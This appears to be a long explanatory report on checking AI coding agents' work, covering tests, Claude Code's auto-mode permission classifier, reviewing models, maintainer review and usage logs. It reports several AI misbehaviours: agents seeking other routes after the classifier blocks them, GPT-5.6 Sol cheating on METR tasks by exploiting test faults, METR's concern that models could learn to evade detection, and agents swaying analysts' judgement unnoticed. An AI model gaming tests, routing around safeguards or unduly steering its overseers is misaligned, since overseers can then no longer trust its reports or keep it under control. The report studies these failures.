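Automated tests are the simplest check. Suppose a test creates 40 tickets that match a search, runs the export and checks that the output has 40 rows. The agent's first version produces 25, so the test fails and reports both numbers. The agent reads the report, finds the page limit, changes the code and runs the test again. Such a test can run as often as needed and normally gives the same result on the same code, but it catches this bug only if someone thought to include a search that fills more than one page.

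A fixed rule checks for a pattern, either in code, as a linter does, or in an action. For example, a deny rule in Claude Code blocks every command that matches its pattern, whatever mode the session is in.

Voria and colleagues' scripts suggest that teams could turn many written instructions into rules of the first kind, since most instructions with a visible effect on the code proved testable. Rules that block an action in advance cover far fewer instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions in CLAUDE.md files, Claude Code's version of AGENTS.md, with the product's built-in controls. A model classified 16.6% of the instructions as having a matching control. Judging by human annotators' labels, only about 35% of those matches were genuine, which would put the true share nearer 6%. A pattern can block a named command, but it can't detect a password inside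 a file or whether someone has given permission.

### A classifier that rules on each action

A classifier can take account of such conditions because it is a language model and can read what the user wrote. In Claude Code's auto mode, an action normally goes through the following steps, according to Claude Code Docs:

1. Fixed rules come first. If the user has written a rule to allow, deny or ask about an action, that rule usually decides.
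2. Claude Code approves reading, and editing files in the working folder, without consulting the classifier. Protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are an exception.
3. The classifier examines any other action before it runs, and allows or blocks it.
4. After a block, the agent receives a notice and looks for another way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the person gets permission prompts again. Approving the action in question switches auto mode back on.

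An allowed action resets the count of three but not the count of twenty. A run that cannot prompt anyone continues without the blocked action, so nobody gets a chance to step in. A supervisor who reads only the final summary might never learn that the agent kept running into the same block.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and most of the agent's actions, apart from lookups such as file searches. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or what its tools returned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that otherwise an agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, or text planted in a web page might influence it. A separate scan looks for planted instructions before the agent reads them. The restriction also means that if an agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether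 the agent looked it up or invented it.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outsiders, releasing software to customers, overwriting shared project history, permanently destroying files that existed before the session, and merging a pull request that no human has approved. It also enforces limits that the user states during the session, such as "don't push". Claude Code doesn't store these limits as rules. The classifier finds them by rereading the conversation, so both the classifier and the agent can lose them when the conversation is compacted. The documentation recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

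The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If the filter blocks an action, the same model processes the same material again, but reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured the effect of the second stage using actions from its own staff's sessions and simulated data leaks.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
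| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 simulated cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the earlier arithmetic, a second check lowered the number of misses because a result had to pass both checks. Here a second check raises that number, because auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

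Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than catches if dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the classifier would block about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones. The false alarms do little harm as long as the agent finds another way to proceed, which it usually does.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not approved overwriting the project's history. The classifier's main weakness is therefore misreading intent, which also causes problems in agents' finished work. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases and an older classifier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code now uses Sonnet 5 by default. The later comparison with human testers, in which the classifier caught 89% of the planted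 commands, used easier cases.

Independent evaluations have found very different miss rates depending on the actions they tested. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) reported one of the highest. Ji, Li and colleagues set 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the risky actions.

### A reviewing model that sends work back

In the usual generate-and-review loop, one agent writes the code. A reviewing model then receives the task, the changed lines and often a list of criteria, and returns a list of faults. The first agent revises its work, and the reviewing model checks the new version. The loop ends when the reviewing model finds no more faults or after a set number of rounds, and a person then gets the result. Some teams also have reviewing models grade the code's design, which is a matter of taste.

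A reviewing model's accuracy depends on the share of real faults it finds and the share of sound code it wrongly flags. *ABSENTIA* (2026) reports both for a system that uses a model to search web applications for security flaws. The researchers ran the system with two models on the same test programs, which contain nine kinds of flaw. The results for four of these kinds show the range.

| Kind of flaw | MiniMax-2.5: found | MiniMax-2.5: false alarms | Claude Sonnet 5: found | Claude Sonnet 5: false alarms |
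|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 60% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 97% | 41% | 100% | 9% |
| LDAP injection | 69% | 54% | 100% | 46% |
| Code injection | 45% | 45% | 50% | 9% |

Sonnet 5 found every flaw of eight kinds and half the flaws of the ninth. It also reported fewer suspected flaws than MiniMax-2.5, 798 compared with 1,258. A catch rate measured with one model is therefore a poor guide to how a loop will perform with another.

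False alarms are a bigger problem in a loop than one would guess from these percentages. Suppose 5 of 100 places in a program are open to cross-site scripting. Sonnet 5 would find all 5 but also flag about 9 safe places, and MiniMax-2.5 would flag about 39 safe places. If the agent acts on every flag, most of its repairs will change code that had nothing wrong with it, and each change may introduce a new fault.

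The test programs contain well-known kinds of security flaw, so a model can check for them. A misread request is harder to find because the code may look normal. Whether a loop can catch one depends on what information the reviewing model has about the task, and Shen and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. They tried several existing self-correction methods on the small model that had broken the rule in 31.1% of runs. One method, DeCRIM, splits a request into separate requirements, criticises the answer against each and revises it. It had to work out from the long history which rule applied, and the model still broke the rule in 31.8% of runs. Another, DVR, also verifies and revises, but the researchers gave it the correct rule and a reliable way to check it, and violations fell to 0.4%.

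The two methods differ in other ways, and both ran on a small model, so the whole gap can't be attributed to information. But the gap is large enough to suggest what to give a reviewing model. In the ticket example, the reviewing model should have the support staff's original complaint and the team's standing instructions. If it gets only the agent's description of the change, it will probably accept the 25-row export.

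As the earlier arithmetic showed, running several reviewing models adds little if they all miss the same flaws. Separate accuracy figures don't show whether they do. In the code injection row, MiniMax-2.5 missed 55% of the flaws and Sonnet 5 missed 50%. The share that both missed could be as low as 5%, because 55 + 50 exceeds 100 by 5, or as high as 50%. If the misses were independent, it would be about 28%. Finding the actual share requires comparing the two models' results flaw by flaw. For the other eight kinds of flaw, adding MiniMax-2.5 to Sonnet 5 might add only false alarms.

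Shen and colleagues' guard offers a more direct measurement, though of two safeguards rather than two reviewing models. They tested its parts separately on the small model:

| | Completed safely | Completed but broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| Putting the rule back in view | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Checking each action | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Both | 81.2% | 1.9% |

Putting the rule back in view left about 14% of the original violations, and checking each action left about 7%. With both measures in place, violations remained in 1.9% of runs, hardly better than with the action check alone. That is two of the 103 scenarios in each of the five repetitions, possibly the same two every time. If the measures had failed independently, together they would have left 1% of the original violations, or 0.3% of runs. Both rely on a model to pick out the rule that applies, so a failure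 at that step would probably disable both.

Asking the same model to check its work may not help either. In the study of security instructions, the model that matched instructions with controls repeatedly reported a match when a control could block the command or file involved but could not express the full condition. A second copy of the model would probably have confirmed the same wrong matches. Developers may avoid some of these errors by having models from different companies audit each other's work.

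### Passing a check without doing the task

A loop stops once its checks pass, even if the agent hasn't done what the user wanted. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with a long history completed 89.7% of tasks, safely or unsafely, when the user had repeated the safety rule and 88.7% when the user hadn't. But without the repetition, violations rose from 1.0% to 12.4%. The researchers found this increase because they checked the final state and the steps that led to it, as well as whether the agent completed the task. Checking the steps exposes an agent that deletes a folder without asking and then restores it.

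*AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incompletely specified tasks, makes a similar distinction. The improvements it measured came mainly from agents finishing more of their work. In two comparisons, the rate of non-compliant completions fell by only about 2 percentage points. The paper also cautions that an agent that left a task unfinished had not necessarily stopped to ask for information.

METR (2026) tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50% time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, and doesn't measure how long the agent can run. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited faults in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by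 any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and the time horizon estimate depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

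METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. All three estimates come from the same set of runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. A team that judges its agents by how many tasks pass the tests is in effect using the method in the last row, because it counts a passed test as a success no matter how the agent passed it.

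METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so it may help to state in the brief which shortcuts are unacceptable. It was also reassured that the misbehaviour was open enough for OpenAI's monitoring to detect. METR warns that if later models show much less of it, they may have learned to avoid detection, and tests before release could not determine whether they had.

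## Expert judgement of intent and taste

An automated check can only apply a standard that someone has written down. To measure agents' work against unwritten standards, researchers have asked people who know the project or research question well whether they would accept the work.

### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with tests that check whether a proposed fix works. In March, METR (2026) compared the test results with the decisions of maintainers, the people who choose which changes a project accepts. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the tests. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each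 patch.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human developers that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, a model's adjusted score was about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

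The tests rarely rejected good work. Maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue. A team therefore has good reason to send back work that fails the tests, but much less reason to merge work just because it passes.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only poor quality is mainly a matter of taste. The Decoder emphasises that many rejected patches had functional faults, so those patches resemble the export that passes its tests with 25 tickets in the file.

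The mix of reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 issues, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed on quality, so reviewers had more to read. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

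Some conditions favoured the agents, as METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests and removed leftover debugging files from the patches. Others put them at a disadvantage, as they had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figure of one half is a poor estimate for current agents. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, far fewer than many background sessions produce.

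The 68% figure suggests that maintainers disagree with one another, because every one of those patches had already satisfied somebody on the project. The maintainers rated about 85% of them as at least four fifths of the way to being ready to merge, which suggests that most disagreements concerned finishing touches. Even if an agent learned one maintainer's taste perfectly, another maintainer would sometimes send its work back.

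### Two research papers

Research offers fewer tests to pass, so evaluating it depends more on judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a central question from each of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors.

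The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents misjudged how much evidence a conclusion needs. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours and test three methods. It tested one, saw some basic positive results and settled on it after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and argued that the kind of detector it was trying to build could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that agent's paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

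The two agents also misjudged when to start again. They made small changes of direction throughout, but neither abandoned its approach and went back to exploring, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing model had recommended rejection.

The agents had access to plenty of criticism. They could send drafts to three external reviewing tools and to a reviewing model that saw only the finished paper. The model never recommended acceptance, and its final reports included many of the objections the experts raised.

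| Expert's objection | From the agent's own final review |
|---|---|
| The five main traits "appear hand-picked" | The traits are "the friendliest possible case" |
| Limited experiments cannot support such a general conclusion | Six hand-designed statistics do not establish that there is "no advantage" |
| The writing obscures what the agent did | "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" |

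The reviews listed these faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. A supervisor who read the first few reviews might have picked out the decisive objection and told the agent to start again with better data. That would have been a brief intervention in a six-day run, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agents could have acted on the advice.

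Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an agent had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the negative findings. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw many of the same faults, although that agent found and used more realistic data.

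Before the runs, the researchers asked 12 collaborators what would happen. Nine of the 11 who answered the question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Most did foresee the agents' lack of creativity and judgement. A supervisor with similar expectations might spend too much time checking whether the experiments run and too little checking whether they are the right ones.

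### Whether the expert stays independent

The maintainers and the papers' authors had formed their standards before they saw the agents' work. A supervisor who has planned a task with an agent, or read its reasons for each choice, may judge the result less independently.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this effect. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended what to do with it. The work involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

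For every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know its preference had been assigned. Because the preference was random, any tendency among analysts to choose the agent's option must come from the agent's influence, not from analysts and agents happening to think alike.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts whose agent favoured an option were 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than analysts whose agent favoured the alternative. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the rate varied by decision, from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity.

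Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, those who had already expressed a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them.

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. In their main analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could not rule out chance (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that p was 0.037 without adjusting for participants' characteristics, and that both tests checked for an effect in only one direction.

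By that stage the analysts were comparing an estimate with a set threshold, which left less room for persuasion, but their earlier choices had helped produce the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the four analytical decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An agent can therefore influence a conclusion through choices made much earlier, and a reviewer who checks only whether the conclusion follows from the numbers won't notice.

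Most analysts did not report the agent's influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

TecnoAndroid objects that following a sound and convincing argument isn't the same as giving up one's judgement. This is fair, especially as neither option was wrong. But an analyst who is persuaded and one who merely goes along both adopt the agent's choice, so neither provides much of an independent check. Suppose two analysts each follow their agent 86% of the time and are otherwise independent. They will agree in 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of cases when their agents choose the same option, but in only 24% when their agents choose opposite options. A manager who treats the analysts' agreement as confirmation may be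 counting the same agent's choice twice.

The assigned preferences were deliberately strong, and an agent that presented both sides evenly might have much less effect. But some evidence suggests that agents have habits of their own. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compares 20 runs each of Codex and Claude Code with human research teams. A basic form of regression accounted for 84% of Codex's models and 60% of Claude Code's, but less than 10% of the human ones. Thirty-two choices that some human teams made never appeared in either agent's work. All the agents had the same prompt, which may have narrowed the range.

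The farming analysts also worked with their agents live. Supervisors might defer more in background work, where they see such choices only after the agent has built them into the result, but the trial didn't test this.

Eleven other analysts chose not to use an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one. Those who worked alone had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain these differences.

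Experts don't always defer to AI. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two thirds of the participating radiologists. Access to the tool didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions. Their question had a correct answer, however, while the analysts had an agent arguing for one of two reasonable options.

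More skill does not always make people less susceptible to automated advice either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice on investments, found that participants with less expertise felt markedly more influenced, but it found mixed evidence that they moved further towards the advice. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool.

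### Writing taste down

No expert can review everything that several agents produce, so teams try to write down the expert's standards for the agents or for the models that review their work. The simplest form is a style rule, such as "button labels in the portal have one word". An example can convey more than a rule, because a developer who points the agent to an existing export menu shows it the wording, spacing and number of options at once. The agent still has to work out which of these features matter.

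A rubric lists criteria and describes good and bad work on each. FrontierCode, a benchmark that the company Cognition published in June 2026, uses rubrics to estimate whether a maintainer would merge a patch. AI Beat (2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours constructing the benchmark's tasks, and that every task has a rubric covering six aspects of the work. The total of more than 800 hours is much more than most teams could spend on a pull request, but a team could reuse a rubric for recurring work.

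Anthropic's account of harness design for long-running applications describes in detail how one person did this. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a sequence of work. The author, an Anthropic employee, wanted Claude to design less bland web pages. Claude's reviews of its own pages were positive even when the pages were mediocre, so the author had a separate model grade them. The question "Is this design beautiful?" was too vague to answer consistently, so the author replaced it with four criteria.

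| Criterion | What the reviewing model had to judge |
|---|---|
| Design quality | Whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood |
| Originality | Whether the page shows deliberate choices or relies on templates and defaults |
| Craft | Whether spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of type are technically sound |
| Functionality | Whether people can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing |

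Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the author gave the other two criteria more weight. The author also supplied examples with detailed scores, to keep the reviewing model's grades from drifting and bring them closer to the author's preferences. In each round, the reviewing model opened the page in a browser, tried it out, took screenshots, scored it and wrote a critique for the agent that designed it. A page went through 5 to 15 rounds, which took up to four hours.

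In the author's view, even the first versions, before any review, were better than pages designed without the criteria. But a written standard can also add a preference that its writer doesn't hold. A phrase saying that the best designs are "museum quality" pushed the pages towards a similar look, which the author had not intended.

For complete applications, the reviewing model needed more correction. At first it found real problems, then rated them unimportant and approved the work. The author read its logs for decisions that differed from the author's own and changed its instructions to address them. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, but the model still missed small layout faults, awkward interactions, and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

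The author also had the agents build a program for making music in the browser, which took about four hours and cost $124. The reviewing model, Claude, could detect that the user couldn't drag a clip along the timeline, but it can't hear, so its feedback was less useful for judging whether the music was good.

### How the grades compare with people's preferences

The scores for web pages generally rose from round to round, and the author usually found later versions better overall but regularly preferred a middle version over the last one. A team that automatically kept the final or highest-scoring version would sometimes discard the page that the person liked best.

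This was one person's opinion of pages graded by a model that the same person had tuned. In a stronger test, several people who haven't seen the scores could choose between pairs of versions, and researchers could count how often the reviewing model makes the same choice. They would also need to measure how often the people agree with each other. If maintainers accept only 68% of patches that their own projects once merged, a reviewing model that sometimes disagrees with a maintainer may still agree with them about as often as a colleague would.

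Kirgis and colleagues compared a model's reviews of two papers with expert grades. The model found many of the right faults but was too generous, mostly returning "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues believe that a better calibrated reviewer might have prompted the agents to change course. They also point out that both papers were bad, so the reviews can't show whether the model recognises quality or rejects everything. Testing this would require including work that experts admire.

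Having several models review the work doesn't replace such a test. In a paper by Serafin Grundl, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), agents and human economists performed the same analyses, and AI models ranked the results. Every ranking model placed all three agents above the human researchers. The agents' work may have been better, but the models may also share a preference for the way models write and analyse, so their agreement isn't enough to show that the agents' work was better.

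### Tacit standards and recorded corrections

One argument for keeping a person in the final review is that people judge work partly by standards of taste they couldn't have stated beforehand, and they discover some of these only when they see a result. The developer who asked for a ticket export may have had no opinion about settings until three unnecessary ones appeared in the menu. If so, a longer brief or more clarifying questions wouldn't have revealed the standard.

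The reply is that a developer only has to discover a standard once. After removing unwanted settings from two pull requests, the developer can add "no options that nobody asked for" to the standing instructions, or give a reviewing model the code from before and after the change as examples. On this view, people should need to review less as the record of their corrections grows.

Anthropic's account partly supports the reply. The author couldn't write adequate instructions for the reviewing model in advance, but could recognise a bad decision in its logs and use it to write a better instruction. METR's results also support the reply for ordinary conventions, since some patches failed for not following standards that a project could state in writing.

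Recording corrections works less well when the hard part is weighing one standard against another. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had a written record of their faults but still couldn't tell which ones were fatal. A longer list of rules might make this harder. The person who wrote the web pages had chosen the criteria, their weights and the scored examples, but still sometimes disagreed with the resulting ranking.

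Past corrections may also be a poor guide to something new. In one run, the author asked for a website for a Dutch art museum. The ninth version was a polished dark page, much as the author had expected. In the tenth, the agent replaced it with a three-dimensional room that had paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries. The author admired this as a creative leap. Nothing in the account suggests that the author had wanted such a room before seeing it, although the written criterion of originality may well have encouraged the agent to try it.

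Even a careful record may be misleading, because people's explanations don't always match their reasons. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement. A rule based on their explanation would have left out the listed price. This is a reason to record which version an expert chose as well as the explanation they gave.

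Another problem is that a supervisor's explanation for a choice may come from the agent. If an analyst justifies a choice in the agent's words and the team adds that justification to its standing instructions, later agents will follow a preference that began with a model as if it were the team's taste. Teams could have the expert note a preference before reading the agent's case, and keep both that note and the final choice. The first preference isn't necessarily better, because the agent may have had a good argument, but the team could at least see whether experts regularly switch towards the agent's choice.

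## Usage records and repository data

Much of what people do with agents leaves a record. Vendors log approvals and interruptions, and GitHub keeps the history of every public pull request. These records cover far more people than any experiment, and they capture work that matters to the people doing it. But they don't show why people acted as they did. A log may show the same approval whether a developer read the change closely or didn't read it at all.

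### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

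Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users who approve each action beforehand seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic infers "some form of active monitoring" because interruptions rose as automatic approval spread, whereas they should have fallen if experienced users had stopped paying attention. The Decoder, however, reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the records don't show whether anyone was watching those turns.

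The rise has other possible explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code's default settings at the time also required new users to approve each action, so the product's design may explain some of the shift.

Turn length could also affect the share of turns that people interrupt. Suppose someone has the same chance of interrupting in every minute and interrupts 5% of turns. If turns become twice as long, the share rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, although the person is no more attentive than before.

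The experienced users may also be unusual. These figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such people may have supervised agents differently from the start, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of how one person changes with practice.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Only the interruptions in the first group resemble catching a mistake, and some of those came from users who had just remembered something they left out of the brief.

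Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This looks better than the *Ambig-SWE* results, in which agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt told them to. But the records don't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

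Most of this activity was closer to chat than to background work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who was still watching could interrupt it. The 99.9th percentile turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Anthropic's post breaks interruptions down by experience and task complexity but not by turn length, so it can't show whether people monitor the long turns. According to a later Anthropic report, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so watching all of it would take half a working week.

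Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks, as assessed by Claude, doubled. The company therefore treats more interruptions by customers as a sign of attention and fewer interventions by staff as a sign of progress. Both interpretations may be right, but the number of interventions is a poor measure of the quality of supervision unless one also knows how many were needed.

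Anthropic cautions against applying the pattern to fields other than software, which accounted for nearly half of the agent actions it examined through its API. No other field accounted for more than a few percent. Developers can test an agent's output before releasing it. In fields where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it, people may be slower to stop approving individual steps.

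### Prompts, plans and settings

In its August post on auto mode, Anthropic takes users' 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many people approve them by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show this, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If one command in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfectly careful user will approve 99%, while a careless user may approve 97% and refuse the wrong ones.

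Plans give people more to object to, and people reject 39% of them. This suggests that many people do engage when the decision concerns their intent, but it doesn't show that they reject the right plans. Some may reject a plan only because they have had second thoughts about their request.

Users have also removed many of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Some of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still received.

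Such figures will become harder to compare over time. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. After that change, a new user who sees no prompts may trust the agent or may never have opened the settings.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often harm occurred under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At severity 7 out of 10 or above, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with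 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Unrequested harm was also more common under manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not flag manual and auto mode sessions equally often. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each cause serious unrequested harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because the classifier's blocks draw attention to harmless sessions, the 63 harmful ones make up only 2.4%. The two modes would be equally safe despite the different rates. Uneven flagging could also make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is.

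Users also chose their own mode, and those doing dangerous work, such as changing a live database, might have kept manual approval. Their sessions would then carry a higher risk of serious harm whatever the mode. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoided this problem by judging people and the classifier on the same commands, though under artificial conditions. Comparing the modes in real use would require assigning them at random and checking all sessions, or a random sample, for harm.

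Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, but people who adopt the mode early may have been more productive already.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Repository data show what happens to the work after a session ends. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers consider it an unusually favourable case.

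Active developers each opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The median pull request also grew over that period, from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept rising as use increased. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, and because two other statistical methods gave much smaller average effects, one of which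 was not statistically significant.

Reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
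| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives rough counts. For every 100 pull requests before, there were later about 310. The number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the additional pull requests were either approved without a comment or not reviewed by anyone.

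The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave about twice as many silent approvals, as one might expect when work piles up waiting for review. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, because a reviewer may read a good change and have nothing to add. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so managers who watched only that number would have missed the change in review.

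### What a flat revert rate can reveal

Although review was thinner, He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because the company would probably have had to revert much of the new code if a large proportion of it had broken the product.

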